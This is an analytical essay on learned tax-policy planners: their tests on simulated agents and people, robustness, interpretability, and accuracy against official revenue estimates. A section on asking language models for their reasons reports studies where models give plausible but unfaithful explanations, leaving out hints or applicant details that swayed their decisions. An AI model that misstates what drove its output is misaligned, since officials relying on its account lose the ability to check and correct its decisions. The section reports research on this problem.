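The AI Economist team came closest to testing this with pandemic policy rather than tax policy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) simulated US states choosing how strictly to restrict activity during COVID-19, while the federal government chose how much to pay citizens in subsidies. The team fitted the simulator to data up to November 2020, checked it on December's data, and then compared its forecasts with real outcomes through April 2021. Simulated deaths and unemployment tracked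 the real trends well when the team used the policies that states had actually followed.

This test compared forecasts with later data, and tax researchers should copy it. But it tested equations that linked restrictions to infections and jobs. The learning agents were the state governments, and the researchers had replaced their choices with the real ones, so the test did not measure whether learned behaviour was realistic. The forecast window was also short. The simulator included only one variant of the virus and no reinfection, which was a tolerable approximation until April 2021 but much less so once the Delta and Omicron variants spread.

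Trott and colleagues then varied the strength of the simulated effects on unemployment and infection to see whether their learned policies still outperformed the alternatives. They usually did, except when both effects were much stronger than estimated. A tax ministry could easily vary elasticities in the same way. This would test whether a policy still works when the simulated responses are too large or too small, but it can't show what would happen if people had an option that the researchers left out.

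In *Tax Credits and Household Behavior*, Dwarakanath, Dong and Vyetrenko (2024) gave simulated households equal, unexpected tax credits. Households with the least savings relative to their spending increased their spending most, as a JPMorgan Chase report had found for real families who received advance payments of the US Child Tax Credit. The researchers describe this as validation of their model, but they already knew the pattern, and they had created the different types of household by adjusting how much each one valued spending and saving. They also matched only the direction of the effect, and a planner deciding how much to redistribute would need to know its size.

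## Tests of learned policies on unfamiliar agents and on people

Back-tests on real reforms are missing, but researchers have tested learned policies in new simulated economies, on unfamiliar simulated taxpayers and on paid volunteers. These tests give some idea of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and in the world.

### The same method in different villages

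Zheng and colleagues ran their planner in 12 settings, which combined six versions of the village with two measures of welfare, and compared the tax schedules from all 80 runs. The median distance between two schedules was 0.15 if they came from the same setting and 0.57 if they didn't. If the gap were equal in all seven brackets, those distances would mean differences of about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket.

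The small distance is a good sign for the training, because a ministry that got a different tax each time it reran its planner would struggle to defend any of the results. But repeated runs in one village share all of that village's assumptions, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumptions are right.

The large distance is harder to interpret. On the maps divided by water, the learned tax rates depended on who could reach the wood. When the two most skilled builders were on the side with both materials, a planner that maximised equality times productivity taxed incomes from 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When those builders were on the other side, the pattern reversed.

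Zheng and colleagues see these differences as evidence that their method adapts, which is partly right. The Saez formula also gives different rates for different income distributions, and some of the 12 settings had different goals, so identical schedules across all of them would be a reason to doubt the planner.

The researchers always scored the planner in the village where it had trained. A ministry would have to train its planner in a model of the country and then apply the resulting tax schedule to the real country. The useful test would be to take a schedule learned on one map, impose it on another, let the taxpayers adjust, and compare welfare with that under the locally learned schedule. A 1% fall in welfare would mean that mistakes in the model do little harm, while a 20% fall would mean that the ministry must model the economy very accurately before it can trust the rates. The distances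 between schedules don't show how much welfare would fall, because two very different schedules can produce similar welfare.

### Taxpayers the planner did not train with

Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) made a similar swap in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, changing the taxpayers instead of the map. They used the AI Economist's village and scored each tax system by multiplying equality by productivity.

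The ordinary planner trained with taxpayers whose η was 0.23, where a higher η means that extra coins lose value faster. The researchers then tested it on taxpayers with other values of η, and on taxpayers trained with 10 or 100 times the usual bonus for unpredictable actions. These more random taxpayers are a crude stand-in for people who make mistakes.

| Tax system | Same as in training | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | More random | Much more random |
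|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US rates | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Ordinary planner | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Robust planner | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

With η at 0.27, the ordinary planner scored 35% below the Saez formula and did worse than no tax. The taxpayers had changed only slightly. For someone with 100 coins, one more coin was worth 0.29 units of utility instead of 0.35. Economists can't measure people's preferences nearly that precisely, so a real planner would probably face a mismatch at least this large.

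Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary learned policies do poorly with unfamiliar taxpayers. The table supports a narrower claim, because in the other columns the ordinary planner roughly matched or beat the Saez formula, even with very random taxpayers. Some other planners they trained failed badly. One trained with η at 0.11 scored 253 with the original taxpayers, well below the 326 for no tax, and another, trained with the most random taxpayers, scored 104.

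Unfamiliarity can't explain everything, though. A planner trained with taxpayers whose η was 0.27 scored only 137 when tested on the same type, so part of the problem in that column seems to be that the planner had trouble learning a good tax at all.

### Training against the worst plausible response

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to stop assuming that taxpayers will respond in the expected way. Their planner looks for the tax policy with the best worst case:

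max over x₀ of [ min over x in X(x₀) of u₀(x₀, x) ]

- x₀ is the tax policy.
- X(x₀) is the set of plausible ways for taxpayers to respond to it.
- u₀ is social welfare.

Suppose one schedule scores 390 if taxpayers respond as expected and 250 under their worst plausible response, while another scores 375 and 330. Ordinary training favours the first schedule, while training for the worst plausible response favours the second.

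Zhao and colleagues count responses as plausible only if no taxpayer could gain more than a set amount, ε, by switching to some other fixed course of action. Without this limit, the worst response to every tax would be for everybody to stop working, and all schedules would score zero. With it, taxpayers can be somewhat irrational, or want slightly different things from what the planner expects, but they can't ruin themselves just to make a schedule score badly.

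To find harmful responses within this limit, the researchers train the taxpayers on a modified reward:

reward = (λ × own utility − social welfare) / (1 + λ)

A taxpayer mostly pursues its own utility when λ is large and only tries to lower social welfare when λ is zero. The training adjusts λ to control how much of its own utility each taxpayer sacrifices, and the planner then learns to set taxes for these taxpayers. Zhao and colleagues proved that a related procedure can find near-worst responses efficiently in certain well-behaved games, but the tax experiment uses a faster approximation without the same guarantee.

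The reported welfare gain of up to 15% matches the robust planner's lead over no tax with the original taxpayers, 375 against 326. With those same taxpayers, the planner scored slightly lower than the Saez formula.

The method is more impressive as protection against unexpected taxpayer behavior. It lowered welfare by about 3% when taxpayers behaved as expected, and raised the score from 123 to 164 in the column where the ordinary planner failed. But the Saez formula scored 189 in that column, a gap well outside the reported margin of error, so Zhao and colleagues are wrong to say that their method performed about as well as the best alternative on every type of taxpayer. On a simple average of the six columns, the robust planner scored 349, while the Saez formula and the ordinary planner each scored 341.

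The main limitation for a national economy is that even the worst response uses only actions the simulator allows, so a planner trained this way is no better prepared for taxpayers who can set up companies. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that good performance under one kind of change does not establish robustness to others. None of the studies they selected tested a change in what the program observes or in how its decisions are carried out. In taxation, such changes would include taxpayers misreporting their incomes and a legislature amending two of the seven rates, and Zhao and colleagues tested neither.

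### The 2020 experiment with people

Zheng and colleagues also tried a learned tax schedule on people in the US, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Players formed groups of four, and each controlled one villager with a fixed building skill. They played four five-minute games in random order, one each under no tax, US rates, the Saez formula and the learned schedule. Players were paid $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility, and earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

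The researchers had to simplify the village for human players. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. Walking and gathering required no labour, and building a house required 50% more labour than in the simulation. The screen showed players how many more houses would be profitable to build that year. People still produced less than the trained agents, so the team divided all the bracket thresholds by three to keep the full range of brackets in use.

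The lack of trade is the most important limitation of the experiment with human taxpayers. Zheng and colleagues attribute the planner's advantage over the Saez formula mainly to the knock-on effects of trade between taxpayers. Those effects disappear without trade, so the experiment can't show whether the planner handles them well with people.

The team also tested a fixed schedule instead of the planner that resets rates every year. They called it "Camelback" for its shape, with high rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and chose it from several learned policies that had matched or beaten the alternatives in simulation. They mention that planners with more random choices transferred less well to people, which suggests that they tried more than one policy on people before choosing. If so, the published result would look better than the result of a fresh test.

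There were two batches of games:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 | 57 |
| Games played | 57 | 68 |
| Games dropped | 6 | 8 |
| Measure reported | Equality times productivity | Utility, weighted towards low incomes |
| Result for the learned schedule | Similar to Saez and US rates, better than no tax | Better than all three alternatives |

In the 2020 simulations, the planner beat Saez by 16% on equality times productivity. In tests with people, the two systems did about equally well on that measure, and the learned schedule clearly won on weighted utility. But the researchers reported a different measure for each batch of tests, so neither result has been repeated, and the weighted utility result rests on only about 17 groups.

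Zheng and colleagues excluded every game that produced fewer than 1,000 coins, because some players had lost their connection or never moved. Those problems probably explain many of the low totals, but a tax that discouraged people from building would also lower output, and this rule would remove the evidence. Excluding games based on connection records, whatever their output, would have been safer.

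People also behaved in ways the trained agents had not learned. They blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and some trapped rivals in corners. The researchers partly attribute this to the lack of trading, since players who can't trade with a neighbour have less reason to want that neighbour to do well. The obstruction contributed to large differences in output between games, which makes differences between tax systems harder to detect.

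The experiment shows that an unusual tax schedule learned entirely from simulated taxpayers can work tolerably well with people, even though they played differently from the simulated ones. It is weak evidence of how the schedule would work in a real country, because players in a five-minute game cannot retrain, retire early, hire an accountant or move abroad.

The test did not include the version of the planner that changes its rates, although that version produced the gains in simulation. Zheng and colleagues left testing it to future research, and no later experiment is known to have tried such a planner on people. Karten and colleagues evaluated their newer planner only on simulated workers.

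### A redistribution rule that people voted for

Researchers at Google DeepMind have run larger experiments with people, using simpler games that have no income tax. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a four-player investment game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Each player decides how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule then divides the fund among the players. Under an equal split, a player who puts in 10 coins gets back only 4 of the resulting 16, so everyone is tempted to let the others contribute.

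Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the other three each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. There are several ways to divide it:

- An equal split gives everyone 4.4 coins.
- A split by coins contributed gives the richest player 8 and the others 3.2 each.
- A split by the share of their own money that people contributed gives the richest player about 2.5 and the others about 5 each.

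The last rule rewards poorer players for their effort, but the richest player loses money by contributing and may stop, which leaves less for everyone.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played this game and to predict how they would vote. A planner then learned a rule that would win the votes of these imitation players. The team tested the rule on new groups of people, used the results to improve the imitation players, and repeated the process. The final rule was close to a split by share of money contributed, except that it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half.

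In the main experiment, 2,508 people played under the learned rule and one alternative, then voted on which to use in a final round for extra pay. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against an equal split, 60.8% against a split by coins and 54.5% against a split by share. In the most unequal games, where the three poorer players had only 2 coins each, it won 47.4% of votes against the split by share, which is not reliably different from half. It also won 62.4% of votes against rules applied by people the researchers had trained and paid to win votes.

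The most relevant comparison for tax simulators was with a rule trained on rational players, who maximise their own earnings much as the AI Economist's taxpayers maximise utility. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human play. The two rules tied when everyone started with the same amount, so the assumption of rational players did the most damage when starting amounts were most unequal.

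A planner doesn't always need human data, however. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a rule to raise total earnings, rather than win votes, using simulated players who gradually learned to increase their own earnings. In a similar game with 236 groups of people, the rule outperformed the standard alternatives. The evidence is less solid than the number of groups suggests, because the program made random moves for players who dropped out, which led the researchers to remove 39% of responses.

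These votes are weak evidence of whether the public would accept a learned income tax. The players received their coins by chance instead of earning them, and people may be more willing to share a windfall than a salary. Contributions were also voluntary, so a rich player could respond to an unfavourable rule by contributing nothing and keeping their coins. A worker who reduces their tax by working less also loses pay.

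### When the rule changes people's behaviour

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes a circular problem with imitating people. To find a good rule, researchers need a model of how people would behave under it, but they can collect data only under the rules they already have.

*HCMD-zero* (2022) deals with this by alternating between training and new experiments. It starts with a random rule, collects people's votes, trains a better rule on imitation players, and tries that on a new group of people. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. Repeating the experiment is practical for a half-hour online game, but with an income tax, each round would require a new law and probably several years of tax returns.

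The best human test so far of a planner that adapts as it goes comes from Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*. In the game, a "manager" gives four players flowers from a pool of up to 200. The players keep some and return the rest, which grows by 40%. If they keep too many, the pool runs out and the game ends. The planner that acted as manager had a memory and could change its allocations every round.

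In the first experiment, with 40 groups per rule, players earned about 150% more under the planner than under the best of three simple rules, and inequality was lower. These results were close to those predicted using imitation players trained on earlier games. In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from game to game under the planner and fell under the simple rule used for comparison, so the planner's success did not depend on players being inexperienced.

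Koster and colleagues then studied what the planner had learned and wrote a simple rule to imitate it. The rule divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round:

w = (flowers in the pool / 200)²²

When the pool holds 190 flowers, the rule shares about a third of them equally, but when it holds 150, the rule shares less than 1% that way. The rule is strict until the pool is nearly full and then becomes generous, which lets players who have dropped out start contributing again.

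This simple rule earned people about as much as the original planner. A retrained planner later earned them somewhat more but divided the money less equally. Players preferred the simple rule, which they considered fairer and easier to understand. However, the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but said only that the planner aimed to make players as much money as possible, so players may have preferred the rule partly because it was explained to them.

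A one-line formula captured most of what an adaptive neural network had achieved, which is encouraging for taxation. It is unknown whether such a formula would work in a tax system. The players were all from the UK and the US, and they faced one repeated decision in a game with fixed rules. Later research has moved further from testing with people. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner for larger networks of players, all of them simulated.

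The experiments also leave out people who try to influence the planner. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will be used for training may change it to get a better rule. People playing an online game for a few pounds have little reason to do this, especially if they will never play under the next version of the rule.

High earners would have a much stronger reason to disguise how they respond to taxes if their tax returns helped to set future rates. Suppose their true elasticity is 0.25, but they delay enough bonuses during a trial year to make it look like 0.5. As in the earlier examples, the Saez formula's top rate would then fall from 73% to 57%. A planner fitted to the same returns could also set the rate too low, and so could an economist. The economist might suspect that the bonuses had only been delayed, but the planner could allow for this only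 if its simulated taxpayers could delay bonuses too.

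## Why learned tax policies are hard to explain

Critics and supporters both call learned tax policies opaque, which can mean that it is hard to understand the tax schedule, the program that changes it each year, or why the schedule's rates score better than others.

### What exactly is opaque

A finished schedule is easy to read because it lists seven rates and the incomes at which they start. A taxpayer can work out the bill by hand. The AI Economist's schedule is oddly shaped, with its highest rates on middle incomes, but that doesn't make the arithmetic harder.

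The program that resets the rates is much harder to follow. Zheng and colleagues' planner is a neural network with a memory of earlier periods. For each bracket, it produces a probability for each of 22 options, so the same economy could in principle get different rates at different times. A government could publish the network so that anyone could repeat the calculation, but the numbers inside it don't correspond to anything a legislator could debate, such as a concern about low wages.

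Even the people who built the system may not know why its rates work. Zheng and colleagues write that their economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules. They can describe the training, measure the welfare gain and trace a few effects, such as how a tax on the best builder lowers other people's incomes, but they can't say why one bracket should have a rate of 45% and not 30%. The Saez formula, by contrast, sets the top rate at the point where a further increase would lose as much revenue as it raised, so someone who disagrees with the answer knows which numbers to dispute.

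Fixing the rates in a statute removes the need to understand the network, but it doesn't supply the missing reason.

### Why a tax needs reasons

A legislator who voted for the AI Economist's tax schedule would have to explain to someone earning $100,000 why their marginal rate is higher than that of someone earning $300,000. The schedule scored 8% higher in a simulation, which is a good reason to investigate it but a poor explanation to give that taxpayer.

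Knowing why a tax policy works also helps a legislature judge when it should no longer apply. Suppose the low rate on high incomes works because skilled builders buy wood and stone from poorer taxpayers. The rate might then suit a country whose high earners run construction firms, but fail in one where they are mostly lawyers. Without knowing the reason, a legislature can't make this judgement or tell which of the seven rates it could safely amend to win more votes.

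Courts may also want reasons for a tax policy. In *How constitutional principles pave the way to eXplainable AI in tax law*, Kuźniacki (2022) argues that constitutional principles require tax rules to be clear and reasonably intelligible, although he writes mainly about software that tax authorities use to apply the law.

There is some evidence that people comply more readily with taxes they understand. The Tax Policy Center's *What are the benefits of simpler taxes?* attributes part of unpaid tax to people who misunderstand the law, though it calls the extent uncertain. It adds that people who can't follow the rules may suspect that others get a better deal. Mökander and Schroeder describe this suspicion in the US, which has many tax exemptions. They contrast the US with Sweden, where most people file with a click on their phone and anyone can find out what others pay. The two countries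 differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of clear rules.

Laboratory experiments are better at isolating the effect of complexity. Bellemare, Deversi and Englmaier (2019), in *Complexity and Distributive Fairness Interact in Affecting Compliance Behavior*, found that complexity made non-compliance significantly worse when the tax went to a morally dubious charity, but made little difference when it went to a charity with a good moral case. So confusing rules seem to harm compliance most when people already think their money is wasted.

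Complexity can also stop people from responding to a tax at all. The experiment in *Complex Tax Incentives* gave one group a simple tax system and another a complex one, then added the same new taxes to both. The best level of effort was the same in both systems, but people in the complex one adjusted their effort less, and many repeated their previous choice. They were no less likely to ignore a large tax change than a small one. This is a problem for a planner that resets seven rates every year, because its simulated taxpayers always take the new rates into account.

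All this evidence is about whether people understand the rules and what they owe. It favours a fixed schedule over one that keeps changing, and a fixed schedule with seven rates would be fairly easy to understand. None of these experiments tested whether people cheat more on a clear tax when nobody can explain why the government chose its rates.

### Restricting the planner to a simple formula

One remedy is to let the planner learn only rules that people can read. Trott and colleagues did this in their simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic, where each US state chose among ten levels of restrictions. Instead of a neural network with many layers, they used a log-linear rule, which adds up a score for each level and turns the scores into probabilities:

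score of level j = bⱼ + Σ wₖⱼ × xₖ

probability of level j = exp(score of level j) / sum of exp(score) over all ten levels

- xₖ is an input, such as the number of people infected or vaccinated.
- wₖⱼ is a learned weight, which shows how strongly that input favours level j.
- bⱼ is the state's general leaning towards level j.

If there were only two levels and the strict one scored one point more than the lax one, the strict level would have a 73% chance of being selected. If infections rose enough to increase its lead to two points, the chance would be 88%. An analyst can read the effect of each input from a table of weights.

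Most of the weights made sense. More infections pushed the rule towards strict levels, and more vaccinations towards lax ones. But the rule strongly relaxed restrictions as time passed, whatever was happening to the disease. Trott and colleagues note that the date is a less meaningful guide than health or economic data, and that a practitioner might limit its influence or remove it. In a real pandemic, a rule like this could relax restrictions just as a new variant arrived. This is the best argument for readable rules, since the same flaw would be much harder to spot in a large network.

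In the simulation, the learned rules produced 4.7% more welfare at the federal level than the policies governments actually followed. This comparison favors the learned rules because the team trained them in a simulator fitted to data from all of 2020, which nobody had when the pandemic began. The published results don't compare the rules with an unrestricted neural network, so they don't show how much welfare the team gave up to make the rules readable.

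A readable rule can still rest on a hidden assumption. The learned federal policy made about $35 billion in direct payments, compared with $630 billion in reality. Someone reading the rule's weights would not see that the simulator treats unemployment as affecting everyone in the same way. The simulator therefore leaves out the extra value of a payment to someone who has just lost their job, which may partly explain why such small payments scored well. Trott and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and "do not endorse" using its policies for actual policymaking.

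A ministry could restrict a tax planner in similar ways. It could require rates to rise with income, forbid changes of more than two percentage points a year, or allow only a formula that ties the top rate to unemployment. Trott and colleagues say such limits are fairly easy to impose, for example by blocking forbidden options during training.

### What simplicity costs

Zheng and colleagues say their results suggest a trade-off between simplicity and welfare, because the learned schedules scored higher than simpler ones but mixed rising and falling rates. They didn't measure that trade-off, because their experiments included no simple schedule fully optimised for the simulated village. They leave the measurement to future work.

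Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether a simple policy can match a complex one. Zheng and colleagues tried a simple linear planner in 2020, and it did badly. But Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the full planner did just as well when they replaced everything it observed with constants, which suggests that a fixed tax schedule might work equally well. In Koster and colleagues' flower-sharing game, people earned about as much under a one-line formula as under the network it imitated.

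That formula is an example of what *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a surrogate, a readable model that researchers fit to a complex one. For a tax, they could train an unrestricted planner, fit a simple schedule to its rates, let the simulated taxpayers adjust to the simple schedule, and then calculate how much of the gain is left:

share of the gain kept = (W_simple − W_current) / (W_learned − W_current)

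W is the welfare score under each tax. If current law scores 100, the learned policy 112 and the simple schedule 109, the simple schedule keeps 9 points of the 12-point gain, or 75%. Giving up a quarter of a simulated gain for a tax that people can understand seems worthwhile, especially as the full gain might never appear outside the simulator.

A schedule that closely imitates the original can have quite different effects, so taxpayers have to adjust to it before anyone measures welfare. The builder in the earlier example paid about 35% of a 300-coin income in tax, but only 20% of the next coin. A flat tax of about 35% would collect the same amount from this builder, but it would also take about 35% of the next coin, which gives the builder less reason to keep working.

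*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) describes a partial solution, though not for taxes. Its method fits a simple regression to a network's decisions, giving more weight to those that most affect the expected reward. A ministry could also search directly for the simple tax schedule that produces the highest welfare, without imitating a network.

Whichever method it uses, the ministry should adopt the simple schedule as the actual tax, not just publish it as an explanation of the complex one. Trott and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation of a complex model may not hold in new conditions, in which case the published schedule would misdescribe the tax people pay.

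### Changing one assumption at a time

Analysts can look for the reason for a learned tax rate by changing one assumption, retraining the planner and seeing which rates change. If the low rate on high incomes disappears when taxpayers can no longer trade, trade was probably part of the reason for it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with divided maps, moving the best builders away from the wood reversed the pattern of rates.

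This method produces explanations that a legislator could use, such as "the top rate is low because we assume that high earners respond strongly to tax". An opponent could then challenge the assumption. But repeated training runs in the same village typically differed by the equivalent of about six percentage points per bracket, so a three-point shift after one new run could easily be chance. Analysts would need to repeat every test many times.

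Testing assumptions one at a time can also mislead. Suppose either trade or a strong response by skilled builders would be enough to justify the low rate. If an analyst removes only trade, or weakens only the response, the rate stays low, and the analyst might conclude that neither matters. Changing both together would reveal the mistake, but ten assumptions make 45 pairs, and each pair needs its own training runs.

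### Asking a language model for its reasons

Officials can ask a planner built from a language model why it chose a tax rate, and the answer will probably be fluent and sound like economics. Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what drove the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, stresses that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers can't directly observe how a model reaches a decision, so they must test faithfulness indirectly, and different tests can give conflicting results.

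Karten and colleagues' planner could give an explanation that doesn't match how it chose its tax rates. Its prompt contains the best tax schedule so far, so the model might copy most of those rates and then explain them with a paragraph about incentives for the middle class. If the prompt also contained a minister's preferred top rate, that rate could influence the answer without appearing in the explanation.

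Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 language models with downloadable weights for this kind of omission. He added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged it. Acknowledgement rates ranged from about 40% to 90% across models and averaged 54% for hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with people. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a ministry that kept only the final answers would miss most of them.

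Models also leave factors out of their stated reasoning when no one has planted a hint. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions, and changed one detail at a time. One model approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a serious problem in one and acceptable in the other. A tax planner could similarly call an elasticity of 0.25 low enough to justify a high top rate or high enough to rule one out.

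Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that models can explain their own decisions faithfully, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, models' explanations of their own decisions removed 11% to 37% of the errors. These explanations also helped more than ones written by other models, even stronger models. This counts against the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a model's explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection because the model lacks access to the processes behind its output.

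But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of steering it into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men.

The test in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is closer to tax design because it involved numerical trade-offs. The researchers trained two models to choose between options such as flats, using random weights for features like ceiling height, and then asked the models to report those weights. The correlation between reported and actual weights was about 0.5, and further training on accurate reports raised it to about 0.75. Even a correlation of 0.75 would leave considerable doubt about how a planner had weighed equality against output.

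Newer models have replaced those in all four studies, and none of the studies involved a tax schedule, so the exact figures may not apply to tax planners. The studies still suggest treating a planner's stated reason as a hypothesis to test. If the planner attributes a low top rate to how high earners respond to taxes, analysts can weaken that response in the simulator and check whether the planner still proposes the low rate.

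A safer use of a language model is to explain a rule that people can already read. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a paper on learning readable rules for scheduling work, suggests checking that the explanation mentions only factors in the rule and gets the direction of each effect right. Officials could check an explanation of a tax formula in the same way.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of why the model produced a tax rate would not show whether the rate is good for the country. Judging that requires evidence about the economy.

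### Are existing taxes any easier to understand?

Supporters of learned policies can reply, with good evidence, that governments already run on taxes and models that few people understand. In *Rising Income Tax Complexity*, Benzarti and Wallossek (2023) counted the words in several countries' tax codes, as far back as the early 1980s, and inferred from their growth that compliance costs have risen steadily. Most of the US taxpayers they surveyed would pay for a simpler system. Hardly any legislators could rebuild a microsimulation model with 200,000 tax records, and no formula produced the current US top rate of 37%.

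This reply is fairly convincing for a fixed schedule. Seven learned rates would be no harder to read than the seven in current US law, and most of the complexity of real tax codes comes from deductions and exemptions, which the planner doesn't set.

The reply is much weaker for a neural network that resets tax rates. A tax code is long, but a lawyer can find the clause that applies to a client, and a legislator can propose to delete it. Analysts can also examine the parts of a government model, as the Congressional Research Service did when it traced a disagreement between two models to their estimates of capital gains. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a large neural network. The AI company Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects its research on the inner workings of language models, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

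Government models, moreover, estimate the effects of a tax that somebody has already proposed and can be asked to defend. Politicians' stated reasons may not be their real ones either, but voters can still judge the argument. A learned schedule could meet the same standard if economists found a sound argument for its rates that did not depend on the simulator. It would then matter much less that a program had found the rates first.

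## What simulators could add to the models governments already use

A finance ministry could use a tax simulator without adopting or even trusting the rates it produces. For example, analysts might use one to look for loopholes in a draft law, then ask a tax lawyer whether each loophole is real. If it is, the ministry can fix the draft and explain the change without mentioning the simulator. If it isn't, the ministry has lost only some of the lawyer's time. This is the best case for advisory use, because people can check the results by other means and most mistakes do little harm.

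Simulators could also fill a gap in the existing models. Microsimulation models can have thousands of adjustable inputs for tax rules, as Brookings notes, but they include few of taxpayers' reactions, which matter most in large reforms. A simulator is only worth having if it improves on the existing models, so how well those models have performed matters too.

### How accurate are official estimates?

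The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) checks its revenue projections every year. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, CBO (2026) reports that the US government collected $5.2 trillion in 2025, $334 billion more than the office had projected in June 2024. That 6% error was about average for the years since 1983. The average error was 8% for individual income taxes and 18% for corporate income taxes.

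A better model of taxpayers would remove only some of this error. Customs duties accounted for $119 billion of the 2025 gap, mainly because the administration raised tariffs after CBO made its projection. Share prices also ended the year 30% higher than when CBO prepared its forecast. CBO says taxpayers also inevitably respond differently than it initially assessed, but it will need up to two more years of detailed tax data to explain the error fully.

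A legislature wants to know how much a particular law would change revenue, which these figures also don't measure. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Revenue Estimating Process* (2019) explains that official estimates compare revenue under a proposal with projected revenue under present law. Only one of those outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the law's actual effect on revenue afterwards. Suppose analysts expect a law to raise $50 billion in a year and it raises only $25 billion. Their estimate was twice the actual amount, but the $25 billion error is just 0.5% of a $5 trillion revenue total, far less than the usual error in forecasting that total.

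The 2017 tax act shows how hard it is to judge a revenue projection by comparing it with actual revenue. Swagel (2025), in *CBO's Estimates of the 2017 Tax Act*, reports that revenue was 99.8% of the Congressional Budget Office's projection in 2018 and 99.2% in 2019. Swagel, who directs the office, calls this remarkably accurate. But the economy was larger in cash terms than the office had projected, which should have increased revenue, so errors in the projection probably cancelled out. By 2022, revenue was 22% above the projection, which Swagel attributes mainly to inflation and stronger output, not to the tax act.

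The official estimate looks less reliable for business taxes. The Joint Committee expected the act's business and international provisions to cost $329 billion over ten years. The Tax Policy Center pointed out that a later official forecast put corporate tax revenue $750 billion below the forecast made before the act. The center calls the comparison imperfect, and both figures are forecasts, but the gap for individual income taxes was only about $100 billion.

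The older case of the 1981 US tax cut is just as hard to interpret. According to Roll Call's *History shows you can't bank on tax bill projections* (2017), the Joint Committee estimated that the cut would cost $747 billion over five years. The government lost more revenue than that, even though Congress soon raised other taxes. But the recession was longer and deeper than expected, so the extra loss doesn't show that the estimators misjudged taxpayers.

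Official estimates have a long public record, but it gives little evidence of how well they predict behaviour after a large reform. Supporters of tax simulators can fairly call the existing models weak here, but they can't yet claim that simulators are better, because simulators have no comparable record.

Existing models are least useful for a tax that nobody has ever paid. *Token Taxes* proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale, and calls for agent-based modelling (simulating many individual decision-makers) of its economic effects. Analysts have no past responses to such a tax, so they would have to use an elasticity estimated for something else. They would have few good alternatives to a simulator, but they couldn't test it on an earlier reform either.

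Most requests to official estimators probably don't justify this much work. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities* counts 2,328 requests from members of Congress in 2022, or about nine per working day. A ministry would probably reserve a simulator for a few major proposals a year.

### Searching a draft law for loopholes

To look for loopholes, analysts would write the draft law into the simulator and give the simulated taxpayers a long list of legal actions, such as delaying income or setting up a company. They would then train these taxpayers to keep as much money as possible, and investigate any whose tax falls sharply while the work they do stays the same.

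Suppose a draft law taxes the first $100,000 of a company's profit at 10% and the rest at 25%. An owner with $400,000 of profit would owe $85,000. A simulated owner might find that splitting the business into four companies cuts the bill to $40,000. A lawyer can confirm this by reading the draft, and the ministry can close the loophole by taxing companies with the same owner as a single company.

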